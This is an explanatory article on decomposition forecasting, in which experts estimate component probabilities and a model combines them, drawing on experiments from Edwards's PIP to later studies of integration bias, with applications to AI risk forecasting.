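# Breaking AI forecasts into component probabilities and combining them with a model

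## Asking experts for the parts and computing the whole

Decomposition is a forecasting method in which experts estimate several simple quantities and a formula or computer model calculates the answer from them. It comes from decision analysis, which applies probability theory to practical choices. Forecasters now use it to estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe, when it will reach a given capability, and how much it will add to the damage from cybercrime. An alternative is to ask an expert for the final figure directly.

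Howard Raiffa gave the classic statement of the principle. His *Decision Analysis* (1968) was, according to INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, the first book to present the subject's foundations widely. He described the spirit of the method as "divide and conquer": break a complex problem into simpler ones, think each of those through, then "paste these analyses together with a logical glue". Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon applied the idea to estimation in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975). To find how many American students dropped out of high school in 1969, they asked people for the country's population, the percentage of it in school, the percentage of those in high school, and the percentage of high-school students who dropped out that year. Multiplying the four answers gives the estimate. Their results suggested that people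 should supply the data and a computer should do the analysis.

The work is divided this way because people can hold only a few things in mind at once. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) gives the example of multiplying 46 by 78, which is simple on paper, but most people lose track of the numbers when they try it in their heads. Forecasting questions become hard to keep track of just as quickly, since four variables have six pairwise relationships and eight have 28. *BARD* (2020), which presents a method for groups to build probability models together, starts from a similar observation that people reasoning without aids can handle simple cases but are prone to confusion in complex ones.

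Forecasters can estimate many probabilities by counting past cases. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics. AI catastrophe has no such record, so direct estimates of its probability vary widely. Lohn cites a study in which a group of sceptics put it at 0.001 and a group of concerned experts put it at 0.25, a 250-fold difference. Those two numbers alone give the groups little to discuss, but splitting the forecast into parts might show that they disagree mostly about one part.

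Knowledge of AI's effects is also scattered across fields. A machine-learning researcher may have a good idea of what next year's systems will do but know very little about how a hospital defends its network. Barons, Wright and Smith, who apply their work to food poverty in Britain, describe the general problem of consistently combining evidence from several panels, each expert in one domain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of work to AI by linking scenarios to numerical risk estimates.

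Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from randomness, and that a single probability doesn't show how much of each is involved. Decomposition does not answer this objection, which would apply to the component probabilities as well as to the overall forecast. An expert who knows nothing about one component will still give a number for it if asked, although decomposition at least makes that guess visible.

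### Terms and scores

A *direct estimate* is an expert's judgement of the final quantity, made without computing it from parts. *Components* are the simpler probabilities or quantities into which an analyst splits the question, and *recomposition* is computing the answer from them with a stated rule or model. In the dropout question, the components are the population and the three percentages, and recomposition is multiplying them.

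*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) describes two standards for judging a person's probabilities, calibration and coherence. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often the events occur. If a meteorologist gives rain a probability of 2/3 on many days, it should rain on about two thirds of them. If it rains on only half, the forecasts are miscalibrated but still useful to anyone who knows that this forecaster's 2/3 means 1/2. Probabilities are *coherent* if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability. Anyone can check coherence immediately, whereas checking calibration requires a record of outcomes. Coherence is also a much weaker standard. Someone in the Sahara who gives a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent because the two probabilities add up to 100%, even though it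 rarely rains there.

To compare forecasts with what happened, researchers often use the quadratic score, or Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The square has a purpose. If an event's true probability is r and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

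(p − r)² + r(1 − r),

which is smallest when p equals r, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. *One Probability, Two Roles* (2026) gives the general form of this result for conditional probabilities, and treats as a separate question whether a coherent set of forecasts is also correct. Because the score applies equally to a direct estimate and a computed one, it allows a fair contest between them. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, for example, used a quadratic rule to compare the two on 32 general-knowledge questions.

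### Three rules for putting probabilities together

Most calculations that combine component probabilities use one of three rules. All three rely on *conditional probability*, the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. The probability of B given A is written P(B | A).

The **chain rule** gives the probability that two events both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Lindley and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.4 to rain tomorrow, 0.8 to rain the day after if tomorrow is wet, and 0.2 to rain on both days. The first two numbers imply 0.32 for both days, so the three are inconsistent. The 0.2 still passes a cruder test, the conjunction rule, which says that two events together cannot be more probable than either alone. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes how intuitive judgement can break even that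 rule.

The **law of total probability** covers an event that can come about in different circumstances:

P(C) = P(C | X) × P(X) + P(C | not X) × P(not X).

In an example from Lindley and colleagues, C is a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years, and X is the development of effective new methods of using solar energy, which was uncertain in 1978. They suppose that someone gives C a probability of 0.5 if X happens and 0.8 if it doesn't, and gives X itself a probability of 0.5. The computed probability of C is then (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.65. The analyst is free to choose a different X, such as an oil embargo, and a perfectly coherent person would reach the same P(C).

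**Bayes' theorem** governs how evidence should change a probability, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. In this form, which *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) adopts for a forecasting system built on AI agents,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, and each colour is equally likely to be the majority. The odds that red is the majority start at 1 to 1. Each red ball drawn is twice as probable from a mostly red urn, so it doubles the odds, and each white ball halves them. Four reds and one white give 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Twelve reds and eight whites give 16 to 1, or 0.94. Multiplying ratios this way is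 valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent given whichever hypothesis is true. Draws from an urn meet this condition if each ball goes back before the next draw, but two newspaper stories that rely on the same leak do not.

### When the parts and the whole disagree

Suppose E is the event that an AI system reaches some capability by a given date, and A the event that spending on computing power doubles before then. An expert gives these components:

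- P(A) = 0.3
- P(E | A) = 0.6
- P(E | not A) = 0.1

By the law of total probability,

P(E) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25.

Asked directly for the probability of E, the same expert says 0.4.

The expert's four numbers are provably incoherent. If the expert treats them as fair prices for bets, an opponent can combine bets on the components into a ticket that costs 0.25 and pays 1 if E happens. The opponent can then sell the expert a direct ticket on E for 0.40 and keep 0.15 whatever the outcome.

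The expert could make the numbers consistent by lowering the direct estimate to 0.25, or by keeping it at 0.4 and raising either P(A) from 0.3 to 0.6 or P(E | not A) from 0.1 to about 0.31. Raising P(E | A) alone would not work, because it would have to reach 1.1. The expert could also change several numbers a little. The theory of personal probability offers no guidance on which of these changes to make, as Leonard Savage, one of its founders, admitted in 1954 in a passage that Lindley and colleagues quote as their starting point.

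Decision analysts have often trusted the computed figure over the direct estimate. Brown and Lindley (1978), in *Reconciling Incoherent Judgments (RIJ)*, admit that they used to teach this themselves, and argue that it can be a mistake. Components sometimes concern hypothetical situations that the expert has never had reason to consider, while the direct estimate may draw on long experience of similar cases whose outcomes are known. Someone who has watched dozens of capability forecasts succeed or fail, but has never seriously considered what would happen if spending stalled, may have better grounds for the direct estimate of 0.4 than for the 0.1.

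*Latent Coherence* (2026) runs the same check on AI models. It asks a model for its direct probability and for every component in separate calls, so that no answer can influence another, and measures the gap between the direct and computed probabilities in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. The expert above has direct odds of 2 to 3 and computed odds of 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of two, so the gap is 0.69. Rescaling the probabilities a model gives to a set of exclusive possibilities so that they add up to 1 removed at most about a quarter of any model's average gap, so most of the gap has another cause.

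*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) compared direct classifications with ones rebuilt from component probabilities and found no general rule for which to trust more. For one system, Laya, the rebuilt answers were more accurate and had better Brier scores, although they differed substantially from the direct ones. For another, Jev, rebuilding the answers in the same way lowered accuracy. When a direct answer disagrees with the one computed from its components, both the direct answer and the component probabilities are worth rechecking.

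### Three places for an error to enter

The expert's 0.4 may have come from sound views about A and E that the expert combined badly. *Integration bias*, called misaggregation in older work, is systematic error that arises when a person combines several judgements mentally. There is good evidence for it. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, report an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged whether each described an engineer or a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the numbers were the other way round. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on "engineer" should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of 5.44, whatever the sketch contained, but the answers were essentially the same. People who had no sketch to read used the proportions correctly, so the error arose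 when people had to combine the proportions with other information, even though they understood them.

People make a related error with the urn. Most find four reds out of five more convincing than twelve out of twenty, although the second is stronger evidence, and the odds they state are far less extreme than the correct ones. In the 1960s, errors like these led the psychologist Ward Edwards to test whether people should judge only the likelihood ratios and leave the multiplication to a machine.

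Even when a machine does the multiplication correctly, errors in the expert's probabilities affect the result. In the worked example, an error of 0.10 in P(A) moves the computed answer by 0.05, and the same error in P(E | not A) moves it by 0.07. If the expert is badly wrong about what happens when spending does not double, most of that error remains in the result. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* works out how random error in the computed figure depends on the component assessments.

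Correct arithmetic also doesn't help if the model is wrong. Someone might estimate the chance of two wet days by multiplying 0.4 by 0.4, forgetting that wet days come in runs. The components are accurate, but the result, 0.16, is half the right answer. Such errors are harder to spot in real cases. Brown and Lindley describe an American defence official who had to estimate the number of Soviet soldiers in Eastern Europe. The official could multiply installations by soldiers per installation, scale up an earlier count by the growth since, or divide a reliable figure for one part of Poland by that part's share of the total. All three formulas are true by definition, but they gave quite different answers with the official's inputs. The formulas in AI forecasts are seldom true by definition, because they rest on contestable assumptions about which events matter and how they depend on one another.

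Computing the whole from experts' estimates of the parts is meant to remove only errors in mental combination, not errors in the components or the model. It may also reduce component errors if narrow questions are easier to answer, as experts consulted for *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a project to model AI-enabled cyberattacks, reported they were. But the analyst's formula also replaces the expert's informal reasoning, which may have taken more into account. The project's models treat all their parameters as independent. A critic objected that attacks would multiply once they proved profitable, which an expert asked directly about total damage might well have considered. The project's team replied that they did not know whether the gain from asking narrower questions remains after the answers are combined.

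## Does letting a model combine judgements remove integration bias?

In research for the US Air Force, Edwards (1966, *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*) tested his idea of leaving the multiplication to a machine. He called the design a Probabilistic Information Processing system (PIP). Experts judge the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence as it comes in, and a computer shows a commander the resulting odds. With five hypotheses and 100 pieces of evidence, the experts have to supply 400 ratios, but each one is a small task and nobody has to keep the whole picture in mind.

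The experts judge the ratio of a report's probabilities under different hypotheses because judging the probabilities themselves proved impossible. Six of the experimenters tried to do that for each of 777 invented reports, and gave up because irrelevant details affected the probabilities. For example, a report that the cake at a diplomatic reception had a flag surrounded by candied flowers is more probable than one that specifies candied edelweiss, whether or not war is coming. The added detail lowers the probability by about the same factor under every hypothesis, so it cancels out of the ratio.

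Edwards expected PIP to help because people tend to revise their opinions too little, as they do with the urn. Psychologists call this *conservatism*. Students in one earlier experiment answered between 0.50 and 0.75 where Bayes' theorem gives 0.95. Edwards and his colleague Lawrence Phillips then ran a version of the urn task using bags of red and blue poker chips in proportions such as 60 to 40. People answered 0.80 to 0.90 even when they had seen 25 more chips of one colour drawn than of the other, which puts the probability that the bag held mostly that colour above 0.9999.

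### The war-or-peace simulation

Edwards set the main experiment in an imaginary 1975. Participants played duty officers in the Pentagon basement and received reports from a missile-warning radar, an intelligence service and photographic satellites. They had to weigh six hypotheses: four specific wars, some other major conflict, and continued peace. Each of 18 scenarios contained 60 reports, most of them nearly meaningless, and began with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war. Edwards chose the 34 participants, all students, by examination after about ten hours of lessons on the invented world. They then had about six more hours of training on their own group's system.

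All four groups saw the same reports. The PIP group judged likelihood ratios and never saw the running total. The other three groups combined the evidence in their heads and gave an updated estimate after each item. One group gave odds, another gave probabilities, and the third named a fair price for an insurance policy that would pay 100 if a particular war broke out. With the insurance prices, Edwards tried to imitate how commanders already worked.

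| What people judged | Who combined the evidence | Odds of war to peace where PIP gives 99:1 | Odds of war to peace where PIP gives 1:99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios (PIP) | Computer | 99:1 | 1:99 |
| Current odds | Person | 4.0:1 | 1:11.9 |
| Current probability | Person | 4.6:1 | 1:7.7 |
| Price of insurance | Person | 1.9:1 | 1:6.6 |

The groups agreed on whether the evidence favoured war. Each of the other groups' final odds correlated above 0.85 with PIP's, but PIP's moved much further. A PIP probability of 0.99 for war corresponded to 0.80, 0.82 and 0.66 in the other groups. Edwards calculated these figures from straight lines fitted to the final odds, on plots whose scale stops near 10:1 for war, so the figures for PIP odds of 99:1 are extrapolations.

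Edwards concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor. "Efficient" is an awkward word here because the scenarios had no correct answer. The experimenters made up the reports, and nobody knows how much more often parachute factories raise their output before a war. Edwards considered scoring the groups by the hypothesis the scenario writers had in mind, but decided against it because the link between that hypothesis and the reports might exist only in the writers' opinions. Instead, he counted a system as better if it reached the agreed conclusion on less evidence.

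Exaggeration also increases efficiency on that measure. If the computer had squared every likelihood ratio before multiplying, PIP's odds would have moved twice as far on Edwards's logarithmic scale, and PIP would have looked twice as efficient as it did, even though no one had learned anything more. Edwards acknowledged that the data could not show which groups were biased. The experiment shows that PIP produces stronger conclusions from the same reports, but whether those conclusions are also more accurate depends on whether the likelihood ratios were right.

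The difference arose at each small step. Ratios above 2 were between six and ten times as common in the PIP group's judgements as among the ratios implied by the other groups' revisions. People who had to maintain a running opinion mostly left it unchanged.

### A test with a correct answer

Phillips's doctoral experiment, which Edwards includes in the same report, did have a correct answer. Phillips recruited six editors of the University of Michigan's student newspaper and had a computer count how often each of 30 letter pairs began and ended words in each editor's editorials. The pair "th" began words about 12 times as often as it ended them, while for "ad" the ratio was 1.2. The editors guessed these ratios without seeing the counts. They also imagined two bags, one filled with the word beginnings and the other with the endings. Phillips showed them ten pairs drawn from one of the bags,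 and after each draw they gave odds on which bag the pairs were coming from. After 40 such sequences, they guessed the ratios again.

The editors were far too cautious when they stated odds directly. Their odds were about a twentieth of the correct ones when the pairs came from the bag of beginnings, and less than a thousandth when the pairs came from the bag of endings. Phillips summarised the shortfall by dividing the logarithm of the stated odds by the logarithm of the correct odds, and got 0.29 for beginnings and 0.08 for endings. If the correct odds are 100 to 1, 0.29 corresponds to stated odds of about 4 to 1, and 0.08 to about 1.4 to 1.

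Phillips also worked out how much weight each revision gave to the pair that prompted it. Most pairs had almost no effect. All six editors said they watched for "th" and "he" as clues, and some gave these pairs far more weight than any others. Yet when Phillips asked the same editors about one pair at a time, they generally gave ratios further from 1 than their revisions had implied. Keeping a running total seems to make people ignore evidence that is weak piece by piece but adds up.

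However, one set of the odds that Phillips computed from the editors' guessed ratios favoured the wrong bag, and another was more extreme than the correct odds. The guesses had an average correlation with the true ratios of 0.50 in the first round and 0.60 in the second, and they were biased towards "beginning". After Phillips divided out this bias, the computed odds fell between the direct odds and the correct ones. He could make this correction only because he had counted the letters, and a forecaster has no comparable counts for an unprecedented event.

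A lean matters so much because it enters every ratio. If each ratio is too high by the same factor b, the odds after n pieces of evidence are too high by

bⁿ.

In the first round, one editor's fitted lean was a factor of 1.2, which compounds to about 6 over ten draws. Another's was 3.04, which compounds to about 67,000. Errors that vary independently from one ratio to the next do less harm because they partly cancel. Measured in log-odds, their typical total grows with the square root of the number of ratios, while the total from a shared lean grows in proportion to that number. A 5% lean in every ratio would be too small for anyone to notice, but over a scenario of 60 reports it would multiply the odds by almost 19.

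Edwards's report also reviews other early comparisons, most of which favour computing probabilities over asking people for them directly. In one, people had to work out which of three targets an enemy was bombing, and the computed probabilities pointed to the right target sooner than the direct estimates. When the same researchers made the task more complicated, the computed probabilities were slightly worse than the direct estimates. Participants had apparently adopted a simpler picture of how the bombs fell than the experimenters intended, so their component judgements applied to a different problem.

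### Why people hold back

Integration bias is only one possible cause of conservatism. *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) compares it with two others.

People might combine evidence correctly but underrate each piece, an explanation called *misperception*. Several experiments supported it. When researchers asked how often various samples would come from a given urn, people's answers were too evenly spread, and their later revisions were roughly what Bayes' theorem would produce from those faulty answers. Edwards objected that each sample contained several draws, which people already had to combine in their heads to judge the sample, so the experiments could not separate misperception from bad combination.

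As evidence for integration bias, Du Charme lists eight sets of results, from military simulations to medical diagnosis, in which answers computed from people's own ratios were better than the answers they gave directly. Some of this evidence has the same weakness as the war-or-peace simulation. In a study of nurses assessing patients after surgery, for example, the computed odds were more extreme than the direct ones, but there was no correct answer to compare them with.

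Du Charme thought neither explanation accounted for some of the findings. For example, people's first revision in a sequence was usually close to correct, and they became more conservative as the evidence became stronger. He proposed a *response bias*, meaning that people may process the evidence well but be reluctant to report extreme numbers. In his own experiments, people judged which of two normal distributions a series of numbers came from. Their revisions were close to optimal while the odds stayed between 10 to 1 against and 10 to 1 in favour, but too small outside that range. When Du Charme started people at different odds, the accurate range shifted to centre on the new starting point. A simple dislike of large numbers would not explain this shift, and Du Charme left open whether people were resisting the numbers themselves or the accumulated weight of evidence.

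Response bias cannot fully explain the newspaper editors' results. At a figure of 0.08, they would state odds of only about 2.5 to 1 even when the correct odds were 100,000 to 1, and 2.5 to 1 is comfortably within the range where Du Charme's participants did well. Phillips's comparison suggests that the editors both misjudged the evidence and combined it badly.

Whether a model helps depends on the cause of the bias. A model corrects errors in how people combine judgements. It also avoids response bias, the reluctance to state extreme odds, because it can calculate odds of 1,000 to 1 when no expert has given a ratio above 10. It doesn't correct misperception, and response bias can return if a component is extreme, such as an event with a probability of one in 10,000.

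People also make the opposite error to conservatism. The people who judged whether a sketch described an engineer or a lawyer gave the sketch too much weight and the starting proportions too little. *Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) lists conservative updating and neglect of starting probabilities among the common biases in human reasoning. An analyst therefore can't correct direct estimates just by pushing them all towards 0 or 1.

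### Overlapping evidence

A computer can also produce an overconfident forecast where a person would have been sensibly cautious. Suppose a newspaper reports that two companies are about to merge. It would print this story with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A second newspaper then prints the same story. If it made its own enquiries and is equally reliable, the ratios multiply to 9, and a hypothesis that started at even odds has a probability of 0.90.

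Now suppose the second paper has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise makes its own enquiries. Once the first story is out, the second appears with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the merger is real, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is not. The second story then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.33. The two stories together have a ratio of 4, which gives a probability of 0.80. If ten papers all copy one original, the correct odds stay at 3 to 1, but a computer that treats them as independent will calculate odds of 59,049 to 1.

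Edwards knew about this problem. He pointed out that evidence can be correlated and still safe to multiply. The Russian army might cancel all leave in the same week that Moscow recalls its diplomats, but if the two go together only because both are more probable before an attack, each keeps its full weight. When evidence overlaps for any other reason, the expert has to judge each item in the light of the earlier ones, which means supplying

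P(Dₙ | H, D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁)

in place of P(Dₙ | H), where H is the hypothesis and D₁ to Dₙ are the items of evidence. Part of the combining then goes back into the expert's head. Dependence can also make the simple product too weak. That a murder suspect is left-handed and that the blow came from the left say more together than they do separately.

*BARD* gives an example of a shared cause that greatly changes the answer. One in 100 swimmers at a competition takes performance-enhancing drugs. A test comes back positive for 95% of those who do and 2% of those who don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. One positive result raises the probability that a swimmer is cheating from 1% to 32%, and a second raises it to 95.8%. Then the doctor confirms that the swimmer had taken a permitted medicine that can trigger the test. The medicine could have affected both samples, so the probability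 falls to 49%. Working backwards, the two results now have a combined likelihood ratio of a little under 100, whereas independent results would have a ratio of 47.5 × 47.5, or about 2,256. The software gets this right only because someone put the medicine into the model, and a program that just multiplied the two ratios would still give 95.8%.

Edwards's simulation avoided most of this difficulty because its writers tried to keep the reports unrelated to one another. Edwards called this the least realistic feature of the experiment and accepted that such material might suit PIP especially well. He thought PIP would still do better in a story that unfolded step by step, though perhaps by a smaller margin.

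### Several things all happening

Many forecasts concern whether several events will all happen, and direct estimates of that probability tend to be too high. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether people would make better estimates if they knew more about the separate events. Twenty-nine students watched a computer draw 40 marbles from each of five boxes. They estimated the probability of drawing a solid or a striped marble from each box, and of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. They then watched another 40 draws from each box and answered again.

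Experience made the students better at ranking the joint events. The correlation between their estimates and the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62. Their average overestimate barely changed, from 0.18 before the extra draws to 0.17 after them. Their estimates for single boxes were too high by only 0.03 or 0.04, so most of the error came from the way they combined those estimates.

Most of the students whose answers were consistent enough to analyse seemed to average the probabilities. A weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the smaller probability and 20% on the larger, predicted their answers better than multiplication did. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, this average is 0.56, whereas the correct answer is 0.40. Averaging preserves the ranking of joint events fairly well, which is why experience could improve one measure and not the other. But an average can never fall below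 the smallest component. If five independent events each have a probability of 0.8, their joint probability is 0.33, but someone who averages them will answer 0.8.

In a second experiment, with 41 students, Nilsson and his co-authors showed half the group their own estimates for the single boxes while they judged the joint events. Overestimation averaged 0.08 in that group and 0.20 in the group that relied on memory. The reminder removed more than half of the error, but its effect varied a great deal from person to person. By the last round, 8 of the 20 students with the reminder rarely rated a joint event as more probable than one of its parts, while 6 made that mistake more than 90% of the time. Those six were also the most consistent from round to round, so they were reliably applying the wrong rule to the right numbers.

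A computer would have applied the right rule, which is to multiply the probabilities. Students with the reminder gave average estimates of 0.28 and 0.83 for two boxes whose true probabilities were 0.25 and 0.85. Multiplying the averages gives 0.23, and the true joint probability is 0.21. These estimates were unusually accurate, though, because the students had watched hundreds of draws. People without such experience may set the component probabilities of a long chain too low, and multiplying them then makes the answer far too low, an error critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

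### Networks built by beginners

A Bayesian network can represent many more patterns of dependence than likelihood ratios and simple products can, because it records which variables depend on which and holds a table of conditional probabilities for each. The software that accompanies BARD lets people without mathematical training build such a network, then does all the calculation. US intelligence research funding paid for its development, and its developers tested it on problems that people usually get wrong.

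One of these problems involves explaining away. If a lawn is wet, both rain and the sprinkler become more probable. When people then learn that it rained, they should lower their probability for the sprinkler, but they often don't lower it by the right amount. Another problem involves the kind of overlapping evidence described above.

Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020), in *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, gave three such problems to 59 people working alone. Twenty-nine used the software, and a control group of 30 had a word processor and general advice about reasoning with probabilities. On the problems' explicit questions, the software group earned 48% of the available marks and the control group 20%. When the marks also covered how well people explained their reasoning, the scores were 48% and 32%. The software group had 3.5 hours for training and the control group 1.5,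 which may account for some of the difference.

The larger experiment in *Individuals vs. BARD* began with 256 people and compared 25 teams with 58 individuals. The teams built networks together and discussed them online, while the individuals used ordinary office software and were taught the best pen-and-paper methods. Over five weeks and three problems, the teams' average scores were higher by 1.4 to 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. These differences are very large, but they may not be due to the calculation alone. The teams also had more people and a report template, and about half the participants in each condition dropped out before the end. Cruz and colleagues provide better evidence about the software, since everyone in their experiment worked alone.

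The team experiment supplied the probabilities in the problem statements, so it is a useful test of whether people can get from given components to the right answer, but it doesn't test whether experts can supply good components. *Individuals vs. BARD* compares a network to a calculator, which is reliable provided that people enter the right numbers and operations. But the people who used the software alone missed more than half the marks on the explicit questions. The software's arithmetic was correct, so they must have lost those marks by drawing the wrong arrows, entering the wrong figures, or misreading or misreporting the results.

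### Where mental combination comes back

Once the components and the model are fixed, calculating the forecast by computer removes integration bias. The computer cannot leave out a starting probability that someone has entered, average where it should multiply, or drop weak evidence. But experts' overall opinions can still influence the components they estimate, and Edwards tested one way this happens.

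Edwards brought back 11 of his participants and had all of them judge likelihood ratios. Five worked as the PIP group had before. The other six could see the system's current probabilities, which changed as they moved their levers. Their final odds moved only about 65% as far, on the logarithmic scale, as those of the people who could not see the probabilities. Edwards suspected that they were partly adjusting each ratio until the display showed the answer they wanted, which would amount to estimating the final odds directly. He recommended hiding the current probabilities from the people who supply the ratios, but admitted that this might be hard to enforce.

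Hiding the total doesn't remove integration bias within a component, because the model combines only the judgements the analyst has split. Edwards's objection to the misperception experiments, that a question about a whole sample is already a question about several draws, applies here too. To give the probability that an AI system will reach some capability if spending on computing power doubles, an expert still has to weigh algorithms, data, chips and much else without the model's help.

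## Deciding whether to split a question

An analyst could split a component again, which would leave the expert less to combine. But every split adds judgements, each with its own error. Researchers have compared split questions with direct ones since the 1970s, and their results depend heavily on what they asked people to estimate. Splitting has worked best for very large, unfamiliar numbers. Fewer experiments have tested probabilities, and their results conflict.

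### Estimating quantities

Armstrong and colleagues asked 151 students five questions, including the one about high-school dropouts. About half the students in each class answered directly, and the others answered sub-questions. The researchers then calculated an *error ratio* for each answer by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. An answer five times too high and one five times too low both score 5, and a perfect answer scores 1.

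The split version was significantly more accurate in nine of the 13 comparisons and slightly less accurate in only one. Splitting helped most on the questions the students knew least about. They had a fair idea of how many families lived in the United States, and splitting that question hardly changed their accuracy. When they estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced, splitting reduced the median error ratio in one group from 103.2 to 2.1. Two other groups improved less on the same question, from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

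The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high-school students sent in for a radio contest. The correct answer was 66.5 million. In one group, the median direct answer was off by a factor of 831, and the median split answer was still off by a factor of 148. The original article misprinted the total as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the error without anyone questioning it.

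MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, argue that people grasp very large numbers poorly. They suspected that much of the success of splitting questions came from problems with such numbers, and reanalysed older data to check. In six problems from a 1988 experiment, the answers had more than seven digits and people's guesses varied widely. Splitting these problems cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. In five problems with smaller answers and less varied guesses, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

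They then recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and tested ten new problems:

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
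| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

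Splitting reduced the error in five of the six problems with large answers, but only the results for area, car accidents and wheat were statistically significant on their own. Among the four smaller quantities, splitting significantly improved the estimates for the coin and made those for Argentine immigrants almost ten times worse.

MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large quantities as about 20-fold. They subtracted one error ratio from the other, which exaggerates the improvement. Dividing the ratios gives a geometric average gain of 4.7-fold, which is still substantial. Their definition of "large" is also rather arbitrary, as they acknowledge. They lowered the threshold to seven digits after looking at the older data, and the number of digits depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco, for example, has four digits in miles and nine in inches.

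This pattern arises partly because splitting a question tended to raise people's estimates, which helped when they would otherwise have guessed far too low and hurt when they wouldn't have. In eight of the ten problems, both the lower and the upper quartile were higher among people who answered the split version. The middle half of direct guesses about car accidents ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, far below the true 24.1 million, while the split version gave a range of 1.2 million to 63 million. For Argentine immigrants, the direct range of 2,000 to 20,000 already included the correct 2,800, and splitting moved the whole range above it, to between 4,000 and 550,000.

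Some of this damage was avoidable. The immigration problem required people to estimate the US population, which an analyst would look up, and their median guess was wrong by a factor of almost two.

### Estimating distributions and probabilities

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found the same upward shift when they asked for whole probability distributions. Their participants gave five *fractiles* for each almanac quantity. A fractile is a value that the truth should fall below with a stated probability, so the truth should have only a 1% chance of being above the 99th. Participants judged the quantity directly in one condition, judged components the experimenters had chosen in another, and devised their own components and formula in a third.

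Splitting had no significant effect on calibration or on the accuracy of people's middle estimates, whoever chose the components. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and the true value was often above the 99th percentile. Estimates from either kind of split tended to be too high, and the true value was often below the 1st percentile. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants said the components were easier to estimate than the whole. An expert's feeling that narrow questions are easier, which the cyber experts also reported, is therefore weak evidence that splitting will improve the final answer.

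Hora, Dodd and Hora also tested distributions in 1993 and got a more favourable result. MacGregor and Armstrong report that splitting improved accuracy for three quantities with at least eight digits, such as a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. The two experiments may be compatible, because if splitting mainly raises people's estimates, it should help with very large quantities but have little average effect across a mixed set.

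This benefit may not carry over to probabilities, because they cannot exceed 1. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that people might have similar trouble with very small probabilities, such as a one in 100 million chance of dying from botulism next year, but they did not test any.

Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability*, asked 36 people to forecast real events, singly and in combination. The researchers also computed the probabilities of the combinations from the single-event and conditional probabilities people gave. The computed forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not. People forecast combinations directly about as well as they forecast single events, so combining events in their heads may have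 added little error for a formula to remove.

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reached the opposite conclusion in two experiments with graduate business students. The students judged how probable each answer was if a related event was true and if it was false, and the researchers combined these judgements mathematically. The combined estimates were more accurate than the students' direct estimates, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. The researchers attributed the improvement to less random error and fewer overly extreme probabilities.

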